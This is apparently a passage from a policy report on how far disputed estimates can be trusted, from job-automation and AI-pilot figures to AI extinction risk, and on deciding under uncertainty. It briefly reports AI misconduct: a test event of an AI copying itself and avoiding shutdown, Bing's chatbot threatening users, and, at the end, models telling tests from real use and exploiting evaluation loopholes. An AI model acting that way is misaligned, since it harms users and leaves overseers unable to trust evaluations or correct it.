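The 9% estimate came almost three years after the Oxford study. By then other researchers had applied the Oxford probabilities to their own countries and reported 35% of jobs at risk in Finland and 59% in Germany. The World Bank did the same for 40 developing countries. These figures differed only because each country has a different mix of occupations, though they looked like separate findings. In Australia, too, the major predictions of job losses came directly from the Oxford study, according to The Conversation's *Should we believe headlines*.

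Endorsement cannot explain why 47% won out over 9%, because the OECD had commissioned the 9% study. In December 2016 a White House report on AI and the economy gave both figures and explained why they differed. TechRadar's *Almost half of all US jobs could be taken over* used the larger figure in its headline, and the Oxford Martin School (2016), where Frey worked, mentioned only the 47% in its news item.

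The meaning of the figures also changed. White House economists used the Oxford probabilities to compare occupations by pay, and got 83% for those paying under $20 an hour. Their December chart presents this as a share of jobs in its title but as a median probability on its axis. Washington Examiner's *White House* (2016) had already reported it in February as an "83 percent chance" that robots would take low-wage workers' jobs. Neither description in the chart supports that, because Frey and Osborne estimated whether machines could do a job, not whether employers would replace anyone.

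In 2018 Osborne and Frey wrote that their 2013 paper "wasn't even a prediction" and had given no timeline. They are partly right, since the paper does not estimate how many jobs would actually be automated. But in it they suggested "perhaps a decade or two" and described their scale of probabilities as a rough timeline, so the date journalists reported came from the paper.

Coelli and Borland compared the Oxford probabilities with changes in US employment from 2013 to 2018. After they controlled for whether an occupation was routine and whether it was manual, the probabilities did not improve the forecast. Five years is a short test for a study that looked one or two decades ahead, but economists already had the simpler classification in 2013.

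### The 95% of failed pilots

The headline number from an August 2025 report by Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab, was that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Early articles differed on how the researchers had reached it. Fortune (2025) described 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. Ramel (2025), in *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals GenAI Divide*, gave the report's own methodology as 52 interviews (5% of which is fewer than three), 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed projects.

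Fortune first reported that about 5% of pilots achieved "rapid revenue acceleration" and that most of the rest had little or no measurable effect on profit and loss. A pilot that saved a modest amount of money could fall short of rapid revenue acceleration without having failed. The report also found that purchased AI tools succeeded 67% of the time and tools that companies built themselves about a third as often, or 22%. Any average of those two rates would be at least 22%, not 5%, so "success" must have had at least two meanings.

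Shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and other technology companies fell sharply that week. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, attributed the fall to both the report and a remark by Sam Altman about a bubble in privately held AI start-ups, so nobody can say how much of it was due to the 95% figure. Earlier surveys had not moved markets, even though the consultancy Capgemini had found in 2023 that 88% of AI pilots never reached production. Kahn thought investors were already looking for a reason to sell.

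The 95% figure was therefore not the first, and the MIT name and a nervous audience probably did more than timing to win it attention. Kahn also noted that NANDA develops protocols for networks of AI agents, so it might gain if companies concluded that existing tools did not work, though he saw no sign that this had skewed the results.

### Fame without policy

A famous figure often has little effect on policy. The 47% estimate led to calls in Australia for a universal basic income and a job guarantee, but neither became national policy. The White House report discussed training, help with job searches and wage insurance. Those measures would suit either the 47% or the 9% estimate, because 9% of 138 million jobs is still more than 12 million.

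An interest group may also choose a figure because it suits a case the group already wants to make, as coal interests did with Mills's estimate. A threshold can win support in a similar way, since 10^26 FLOP placed no immediate burden on any existing product.

Interests explain the success of the 47% figure less well, because people with different aims used it. Advocates of a basic income cited it as a reason to share income, White House economists used it to argue for retraining, and the consultancy Deloitte applied its underlying probabilities to Britain. More people repeated the figure because it was useful to all of these groups.

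## What makes an estimate worth trusting?

Few of the people who repeated the 47% estimate of jobs at risk could have redone the calculation. Readers who can't check a figure themselves need other signs that it is sound. Nine practices provide them: open data and code, a stated date and scope, a range with an explanation of what it means, sensitivity analysis, dated records of method changes, independent replication, measured data, disclosed funding, and scoring against outcomes. None of these makes an estimate correct, but each makes it easier to find out if it is wrong. Public health, intelligence and climate science have written rules requiring some of them.

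### What a checklist achieves

Health statisticians face the same problem as Bitcoin's analysts, because many countries have no good data. Stevens, Hogan and Boerma noted in *Improving reporting of health estimates* (2016) that for more than half of 35 health indicators, fewer than three-quarters of countries had data. Statisticians fill the gaps with models. In 2016 a working group convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) published GATHER, a checklist of 18 items that researchers should report with any such estimate.

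Cokljat, Henderson and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting of health estimates prior to GATHER*, checked 212 studies from 2010 to 2015 against the GATHER checklist. On average, the studies reported 47% of the items.

| Item on the checklist | Studies that reported it |
|---|---|
| Funding sources | 77.8% |
| Numerical measure of uncertainty | 72.6% |
| Exact quantity, population and period | 67.9% |
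| Results of model tests or sensitivity analysis | 24.5% |
| Which sources of uncertainty the range includes | 19.3% |
| Input data in a usable file | 6.1% |
| How to get the code | 2.8% |

Most researchers reported the items that take a line or two. Few provided what an outsider needs to redo the work. Providing it takes staff time and can conflict with privacy law or someone else's ownership of the data. When researchers cannot share data, GATHER lets them name whoever holds it instead.

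Checklists seem to improve reporting. Marušić and Campbell (2016) write in *Reporting guidelines in global health research* that studies have clearly shown that trial reports are more complete when journals endorse CONSORT, the checklist for randomised trials. The gain can be modest. *Poor reporting quality of observational clinical studies comparing treatments of COVID-19* examined 147 papers and found that those citing a similar checklist reported 53.5% of its items, compared with 44.8% for the rest. Only 14 papers cited the checklist, and careful authors may be more likely to cite it.

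Early compliance with GATHER was poor among asthma estimates. In *Models for estimating and projecting global, regional and national prevalence*, Bhuia, Islam and colleagues (2020) found that three of the 20 papers published after the checklist had followed it, though their search ended in September 2017. In *Compliance of WHO and UNICEF estimates of national immunization coverage*, Danovaro-Holliday, Gacic-Dobo and colleagues (2021) report that WHO and UNICEF staff judged their own vaccination estimates to fully meet 17 of the 18 items. The staff met the code requirement by offering to e-mail the code on request. They note that compliance gives readers what they need to judge an estimate but does not show that the estimate is good.

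Stating the date and scope takes almost no effort, yet 32% of the cryptocurrency studies that Sai and Vranken analysed did not document when the researchers took their measurements. Koomey's 2019 rules for Bitcoin estimates require the exact day and also advise against extrapolating into the future. The advice against extrapolating is too strict for anyone who has to plan power stations, because a projection that states its conditions and shows how the result changes with them, as Berkeley's does for data centres, is more useful to them than no projection.

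### Ranges and sensitivity

A narrow range can still leave out the largest source of error. Bhuia and colleagues list the asthma figures from successive editions of the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates illness and death worldwide.

| Edition | People with asthma, millions | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 242 | 238–245 |
| 2015 | 358 | 323–393 |
| 2017 | 273 | 242–305 |

Asthma cannot have become almost 50% more common in two years and then a quarter less common in the next two. Most of the movement must come from changes in data, definitions and models, which the ranges did not cover. This happened even though the 2015 edition was one of only five of the 108 studies in the review to publish its code. A useful range therefore comes with a statement of what its makers allowed to vary.

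Sensitivity analysis shows how far a result moves when its assumptions change. In a 2020 *Nature* manifesto on models, Andrea Saltelli and colleagues recommended varying all the uncertain inputs at once, because changing them one at a time misses their combined effect. Changing one assumption at a time in Berkeley's projection of US data-centre electricity use in 2030 moved the result between 578 and 782 TWh, while setting them all low or all high gave 521 and 843 TWh. Those extremes are unlikely, since every input would have to err in the same direction. Saltelli recommends running the model many times with random combinations of inputs and reporting the spread of results.

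Sensitivity analysis requires analysts to defend a range for every input, and if those ranges are guesses, the result is a guess too. Only a quarter of the asthma studies included one. Saltelli and colleagues also warned that extra complexity can make a model less useful, and that modellers should sometimes admit that nobody knows. Their manifesto sets out principles but has no checklist, so compliance is hard to measure.

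### Words for likelihood

US intelligence agencies wrote their rules on uncertainty after the failure of their October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which the National Intelligence University lists among those that contained unexplained statements of confidence. In 2004 Congress required the agencies to check whether their reports expressed uncertainty properly, and a 2007 directive turned this into standards. The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, ties seven pairs of phrases to percentages.

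The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. In the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), likelihood is a probability, while confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree.

| Phrase | US intelligence | Climate panel |
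|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |

A 60% chance is "likely" in the table US analysts use to match words to probabilities, and "about as likely as not" in the climate panel's table. Readers who have neither table differ even more. Full Fact's *How to communicate uncertainty* reports that some people take "likely" to mean 60% and others 30%. Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, argue that the words remain imprecise even when they are given numerical ranges.

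It is also doubtful that analysts follow the official scale. A commentary in The Cipher Brief claimed that they seldom use it because it is cumbersome, and described debates over whether something was "likely" or "very likely". Reviewers grade intelligence reports against the directive, but van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, questioned whether their grading method is reliable or valid. The agencies have also tried using percentages. According to an article from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency put them into two of its main publications in January 1976. Officials were still revising the rules nearly four decades later.

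Such verbal scales work poorly for AI risk. A 10% chance of an AI takeover within a year would count as "very unlikely" in an intelligence report, and the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction falls below the lowest category, which starts at 1%. A plain percentage is better. The climate panel's separate confidence rating would still help, because it would show readers that a survey median of 5% rests on weak evidence and little agreement.

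### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Officials and journalists often leave out ranges for fear of seeming incompetent. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers to test whether this fear is justified.

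In the first experiment, people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only the best guess, for example 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third group read that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Participants then rated how uncertain the number seemed and how much they trusted it and its source. The next table shows pooled results from the four online experiments. Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

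| Effect compared with the best guess alone | Adding a range | Adding a vague caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Number seems uncertain | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving a range made people see a number as uncertain but lowered their trust only a little. A vague caveat lowered trust much more, and the word "estimated" had no detectable effect on perceived uncertainty or trust. On the BBC site, adding the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem less certain without significantly lowering trust in it or in the statisticians.

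The third experiment used a much wider range, a fall in unemployment of between 17,000 and 215,000. Trust in the number did not drop significantly when the article also gave the best guess of 116,000. When it gave only the two ends, trust fell by about a third of a standard deviation. The EIA made the mistake of giving only the two ends in its 2024 estimate of Bitcoin mining's electricity use.

Larger studies mostly agree. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues told 10,519 people in 12 countries that the COVID-19 hospitalisation rate was 17%, with or without a range of 10% to 34%. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and did not significantly affect trust in its source. In a second study, of 2,309 British adults, a range did not significantly affect trust in the number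 or its source, even for a forecast of deaths. Three of the original researchers took part, so the replication was not fully independent. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies from the wider literature and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Most of those studies used fictitious situations.

Average reactions to stated uncertainty hide the people who react badly. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that 25–49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% saw the opposite. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reports that showing a margin of error with a plain-language summary made a health claim seem less trustworthy in a Norwegian trial, but a parallel American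 trial found no significant drop. Prior beliefs may also matter. Van der Bles and colleagues found that attitudes to immigration did not change how people responded to uncertainty about migration figures, but *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect varied with how well the evidence fitted what people already thought.

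These findings support publishing a range with any figure for electricity or compute, but they are weaker support for doing so with probabilities of catastrophe. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* noted that van der Bles and colleagues had not tested probabilities attached to beliefs. The uncertainty about AI risk is also mostly disagreement among experts. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that telling people about such disagreement had a small negative effect (−0.12).

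### Records, measurements and money

Global vaccination coverage appeared to fall in 1998. Danovaro-Holliday and colleagues explain that India, Indonesia and Bangladesh had switched from administrative reports to household surveys, which gave lower figures. Children were no less protected than before, but anyone who read the series without a record of the change would have mistaken the drop for a health crisis. The surveys also exposed years of overstated reports, which shows why measured data matter. Measurement is the most expensive of the nine practices, as Koomey's studies of data centres showed.

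The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance lists 17 numbered versions of its Bitcoin index between July 2019 and February 2025. When a data source became unreliable in May 2021, the Centre took down its power estimates and restored them the next day with a different update interval. Digiconomist's index showed the same figure for months in 2018 without notice.

Cambridge's record of its methods also let its rivals criticize its estimate. De Vries pointed out on his blog that the data Cambridge used for old machines from July 2021 to May 2022 overstated the number of Antminer S7s. Sai and Vranken agreed, since the implied number, up to four million, was far above what the manufacturer's own filings supported. The record still omits the exact parameter values behind each old version.

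Visible corrections can embarrass an institution, but early candour seems to help here too. The review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* reports that people who heard about the uncertainty at the start lose less trust when the evidence changes.

Replication is most useful when the second team uses different inputs, but the Bitcoin models shared a 5-cent power price. Rebuilding a model from scratch with fresh data takes nearly as much work as the original study, so critics often repair a published model instead.

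Disclosing funding lets readers decide how closely to check an estimate. *Equivalent user experience and improved community augmented meta-analyses knowledge* cites evidence that lay readers become more vigilant when they learn of a financial motive. But they may also dismiss sound work by people with a financial stake, such as Bevand.

### Scoring forecasts

Forecasters can go further and let events judge them. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

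Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. Suppose three people forecast the same five events, of which four happen.

| Forecast for every event | Score for each event that happens | Score for the one that does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

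The 80% forecaster scores best because 80% of the events happened. The score penalises both underconfidence and overconfidence, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. For example, Metaculus's December 2021 forecast of a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine scores 0.44, and its 70% forecast two weeks before the invasion scores 0.09.

This method fails for a distant, unique event. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and none happens. They score 0.01 and 0.0001, so the sceptic gets the better score even if 10% was the right figure. Judges would have only one such event to score, but if the true chance were 10%, they would need about 120 similar, independent events to be 95% sure that the 10% forecaster had the better average.

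Researchers therefore score forecasts on nearer-term questions as a substitute. But these questions may test the wrong skill, as the ones about exam scores in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament probably did.

### Agreeing in advance on what would change your mind

A better stand-in is an event that rival views predict differently. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents look for such events together and say beforehand how each result would move them. Their answers must fit together:

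risk now = (chance of the event × risk if it happens) + (chance it does not happen × risk if it does not)

Here is an invented pair of forecasters.

| | Worried | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 20% | 1% |
| Chance of the test event by 2030 | 60% | 10% |
| Risk if it happens | 22% | 7.3% |
| Risk if it does not | 17% | 0.3% |

The gap is now 19 percentage points. It shrinks to 14.7 if the event happens and to 16.7 if it does not. It can shrink in both cases only because the two disagree about how likely the event is. If they gave it the same probability, the expected gap would stay at 19 points, however much the outcome changed their estimates.

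The Forecasting Research Institute took this approach in an exercise with 22 people, some of them worried experts and some sceptics. The best test event they found was a report by METR or a similar evaluator, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The two sides were much closer about the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon serious harm might come. Many hours of discussion barely changed anyone's mind, but the exercise turned a disagreement over total risk into a question about timing that evidence can help answer.

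### Five estimates compared

The ratings below are judgements, and some rows matter more than others. Researchers can't measure the probability of extinction, so a survey's low rating for measured data reflects a limit on what it can show, not carelessness. Digiconomist's lack of a change log is a fault its owner could have fixed at any time.

| Practice | Cambridge index | Digiconomist | Researcher surveys | METR's time horizon | Outside compute estimates |
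|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open data and code | Partly: data and formulas public, old settings missing | Poor: outsiders cannot rerun it | Partly: wording and results public | Partly: outsiders can redo the curves but lack data on who timed which task | Good: Epoch AI publishes its method and totals |
| Date and scope | Good: a figure for each day, Bitcoin only | Partly: daily, but once frozen for months | Partly: exact wording, often no end date | Good: dated, with notes on what the hours mean | Good: one total for one named model |
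| Range with its meaning | Good: rules for floor and ceiling | Partly: a minimum beside the best guess | Partly: spread of opinion, not a margin of error | Good: 95% range for each model | Good: 90% range for each model |
| Sensitivity analysis | Partly: users can change the power price | Partly: de Vries's 2018 paper varied machine lifetime | Good: random groups saw different wordings | Partly: two task sets compared | Partly: anyone can vary the inputs |
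| Dated record of changes | Good: 17 numbered versions | Poor: no change log | Good: same questions in dated rounds | Good: old models re-estimated on new tasks | Partly: two totals for GPT-4.5 |
| Independent replication | Partly: Bevand's similar method shares the power price | Poor: Bevand's check gave far lower figures | Partly: mostly the same team | Partly: outsiders redid the statistics, not the timing | Partly: GPT-4 figures share one leak |
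| Measured data | Partly: sales records and a survey of firms | Poor: assumes the share spent on power | Poor: opinions only | Good: timed people and tested agents, though it estimated many of the longest tasks | Partly: only where developers disclose inputs |
| Disclosed funding and interests | Good: names its partners | Partly: known owner | Partly: states payments to respondents | Partly: a non-profit that needs access to companies' models | Partly: Epoch AI is open about its role, but leakers are anonymous |
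| Scoring against outcomes | Partly: checked against sales data, then revised | Poor: a long-run target is hard to prove wrong | Poor for extinction, possible for nearer dates | Partly: trend testable within months, but company tasks give shorter horizons | Good: off by a factor of 2.2 on average where the true total is known |

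## What can a government do while the number is still disputed?

Officials often have to decide before anyone has produced an estimate worth trusting. Sometimes the dispute makes no difference, because every serious estimate leads to the same decision. A break-even test shows when that is so. A measure is worth its cost if:

probability of harm > cost ÷ (harm × share of the risk removed)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. This example uses invented values for the harm an AI catastrophe would do, $1,000 trillion, and for the share of the risk a measure would remove, 1%. The probabilities are the two median estimates for extinction by 2100 from the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

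| Cost of the measure | Break-even probability | If the risk is 0.38% | If the risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1% | Act | Act |
| $100 billion | 1% | Do not act | Act |
| $1 trillion | 10% | Do not act | Do not act |

The measure is worth $38 billion to someone who believes the superforecasters and $300 billion to someone who believes the experts. The two sides would disagree about whether to adopt it only if its cost fell between those amounts. Outside that range, officials can decide without knowing who is right.

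*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) applied a similar test to the risk that scientific progress leads to engineered pandemics and other biological disasters. Science would stop being worth its risks if such disasters killed about 0.16% of humanity a year, equivalent to half of humanity every 320 years. Forecasts from the same tournament implied annual death rates of 0.0385% for experts and 0.0021% for superforecasters. These estimates differ 18-fold, but both are well below the break-even level.

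### The other numbers in the formula

The test works only if officials can agree on the harm and on how much of the risk a measure removes, and both are as contested as the probability. The Stanford economist Charles Jones shows how much depends on them in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the $10 million at which US agencies value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year of US economic output per head. He assumes that the risk of extinction is 1% over about ten years, that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it.

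| Case | Best spending, share of output each year |
|---|---|
| Jones's starting assumptions | 15.8% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| At most 20% of the risk is removable, not 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's output achieves 20% of the possible reduction, not 50% | 7.2% |
| Risk of 0.1% | Nothing |
| Spending five times less effective | Nothing |

By Jones's approximation, spending nothing is the best choice if the risk is below about a third of 1%. It is also the best choice if spending is only a fifth as effective as assumed, and nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of AI safety work removes. Governments could therefore agree on the probability and still disagree about how much to spend.

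Very large harms cause a different problem, because even a tiny probability can justify the spending. At $10 million a life, eight billion deaths would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, 80 times the invented figure above. The break-even probability for the $100 billion measure would fall from 1% to about 0.013%, and even the superforecasters' estimate would justify it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculated that at a risk of about 1%, society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid disaster. But their calculation assumes that the spending guarantees a good outcome, which no real measure can do.

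Counting future generations makes the harm so large that almost any sacrifice to prevent it seems justified. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments cannot base policy on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most, because it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

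Measures can also do harm. Suppose the $10 billion measure removes 1% of the risk but adds back 0.8% by driving development to less careful countries. The net reduction is only 0.2%, so the break-even probability rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, above the superforecasters' estimate. If a measure adds more risk than it removes, no probability can justify it. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that people can imagine other unlikely disasters too. When there are enormous imagined harms on both sides, the formula's result depends mostly on which ones its user finds more believable.

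### Choosing without picking a winner

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has spent years criticising what he calls "incredible certitude". In *Communicating uncertainty in policy analysis*, Manski (2019) describes analysts who routinely give exact predictions that depend on unsupported assumptions. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2018) explains that officials who take an estimate to be accurate see no reason to pay for better data or to hedge against being wrong.

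Rival analysts can produce "dueling certitudes", contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions. *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2026) gives the example of two American climate reports from 2025. The National Academies did not discuss the cost of cutting emissions, while five contrarian scientists working for the Department of Energy played down the damage from warming. Manski credits the contrarians with a serious attempt at a break-even test. They argued that emission controls would not pay if a doubling of carbon dioxide warmed the planet by less than 2°C, and would become urgent if it caused more than 4.5°C of warming.

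Honest ranges can be very wide. Manski (2020), in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, reported that between 0.4% and 52.5% of people in Illinois had caught the virus by 24 April 2020. Officials cannot find the best policy with a range like that, but they can limit how badly they go wrong. Manski recommends choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between the result of a choice and the result of the best choice in hindsight. For the invented $100 billion measure, the regrets are:

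| Choice | Regret if the risk is 0.38% | Regret if the risk is 3% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | $62 billion | None | $62 billion |
| Do nothing | None | $200 billion | $200 billion |

The rule favours acting, and would for any cost up to $169 billion. Officials who planned only for the worst case would accept a cost of up to $300 billion, because they would ignore the lower estimate. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) criticises worst-case planning as often too conservative. According to Northwestern University's *US climate policy should be thought of more like insurance* (2026), Manski compares his approach to buying insurance, which people do because they cannot predict the future.

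Economists have applied the rule to climate policy. In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) addressed disputes over which climate model is right and what discount rate to use, meaning how much less a future loss should count than a present one. They looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the models and the range of discount rates economists had used, rather than averaging the models. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applied the rule to rival combined models of the climate and the economy. As its title states, guarding against error favoured faster cuts.

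The rule removes the need to weight the estimates, but someone still has to decide which ones to include. Adding a 10% estimate of the AI risk would raise the rule's spending limit for the invented measure from $169 billion to $519 billion. Only the highest and lowest estimates count, so a careless guess can have more influence than a careful study. Officials therefore need to check the extreme estimates most closely.

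Robert Lempert of RAND, an American research institute, describes robust decision-making in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025). Analysts using this method test each strategy against many plausible futures instead of looking for one best policy. They aim to improve the decision rather than the prediction.

Stronger defences against cyberattacks would probably be useful even if the risk of extinction from AI were zero. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found growing evidence that attackers already use AI. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said in September that the risks had grown and that countries must build their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*).

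Manski also suggests trying different policies in different places and shifting towards those that work. Something like this happened with Bitcoin mining when New York froze some permits and Texas accommodated miners. It was a poor experiment because miners could move between states. The approach would fail for an AI takeover, since a disaster that began under one government's lax rules would not stay within its borders.

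### What a year's delay costs

Suppose officials think the 0.38% and 3% estimates are equally likely, and a year of research would show which is right. If they adopt the $100 billion measure now, they gain $200 billion if the higher estimate is right and lose $62 billion if the lower one is, an average gain of $69 billion. If they wait, they can adopt it only if the higher estimate proves right, for an average gain of $100 billion minus the cost of the delay. Waiting is better unless more than about a fifth of the total risk falls within that year.

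The timing of the risk can matter more than its size. If the risk were spread evenly until 2100, each year would carry little more than 1% of it, and waiting a year would do little harm. If it were spread evenly over the next three years, the period Paul Christiano warned about, each year would carry a third of it, and officials should act now.

The calculation also assumes that the research succeeds. That was reasonable for Bitcoin's electricity use, because the survey that a lawsuit stopped in 2024 would have brought in its first replies within weeks. It is not reasonable for the risk of human extinction from AI, because months of paid argument in the tournament hardly changed either side's views.

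Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting early and waiting for conclusive data an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The case for caution about the technology itself is stronger when the harm cannot be undone. Jones cites a 2024 result by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who showed that it can be best to delay adopting a powerful technology in that situation.

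Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish rules that limit what developers may do from rules about how they work, such as registering models or reporting incidents. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone limits, but argue that it is a reason to adopt registration and reporting rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

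A government that waits for evidence may wait a long time, especially when companies hold the data. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, since a plaintiff could use the documents in court.

Casper and colleagues list 15 reporting and oversight measures. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine, while Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, a government institute that studies AI risks.

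Casper and colleagues quote an opposing article by Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, and 16 co-authors, who want "highly committal" policy to meet a high standard of evidence. Casper's group objects that five of the 17 had industry ties the article did not disclose. But the two groups disagree less than this suggests, because reporting rules are not highly committal, and Bommasani's group also called for a model registry and incident reporting. The main difference is that Casper's group wants governments to require both.

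Casper and colleagues probably underestimate the resistance to reporting rules. They describe registering a model as a negligible amount of extra paperwork, but Bitcoin miners went to court over a questionnaire issued without public comment. A reporting rule therefore needs to go through the ordinary procedure, including public comment. That takes months, which is a reason to start early.

The British government has not ruled out further AI regulation. In September 2026 a spokesperson said "we should not assume" the existing rules would always be sufficient (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). A week later, Narayan (2026) told a parliamentary committee that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the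 risks go away (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026).

Reynolds argued that one country's law would remove little of the risk, not that the risk is small or the evidence weak. The less of the risk a law removes, the higher its break-even probability, however dangerous AI is. That is a fair objection to a British limit on the most advanced models, but it has less force against a duty to report incidents in Britain, which would give ministers information whatever other countries did.

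### Rules that officials can change

Officials risk less by acting early if they can reverse the decision. Suppose the hypothetical $100 billion measure costs $10 billion a year for ten years and its benefits also arrive evenly. If officials learn after two years that the lower estimate was right and cancel the measure, their regret is about $12 billion, compared with $62 billion if it runs for all ten years.

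A threshold that officials can revise, such as the EU's for training compute, works in the same way. If they can only raise it, as in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, they can't correct a threshold that was set too high.

An expiry date, like those on Plattsburgh's pause and New York State's permit freeze, forces legislators to look at the evidence again. But the date may arrive before anyone has gathered that evidence, and companies may just wait for the restriction to end. Expiry dates are more useful when the same law requires companies to report the data legislators will need.

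Officials can also agree in advance what they will do in response to particular findings. Berkeley's lowest and highest projections for US data centres in 2030 are 521 and 843 TWh. With steady growth from the 2024 level, electricity use in 2026 would be about 268 TWh on the low path and 314 TWh on the high path. The EIA's proposed 2027 survey would cover 2026, so planners could decide now to approve extra power stations only if the total came out near the higher figure. To tell the two paths apart, the survey would need to count the same kinds of site as Berkeley does and be accurate to within about 8%.

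For AI, such agreements are called "if-then" commitments. A company or government commits to a certain step, such as tightening security or delaying release, if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks, most of them voluntary, in 2025. Narayan's letter to the committee named no observation that would make ministers act, so nobody can hold them to such a commitment.

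An AI model can affect the results of its own tests, a problem that doesn't arise when metering electricity. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed, and a rule triggered only by test results might never take effect. Compulsory reporting of incidents in real use would give officials a second signal, although some harm might already have happened by then.
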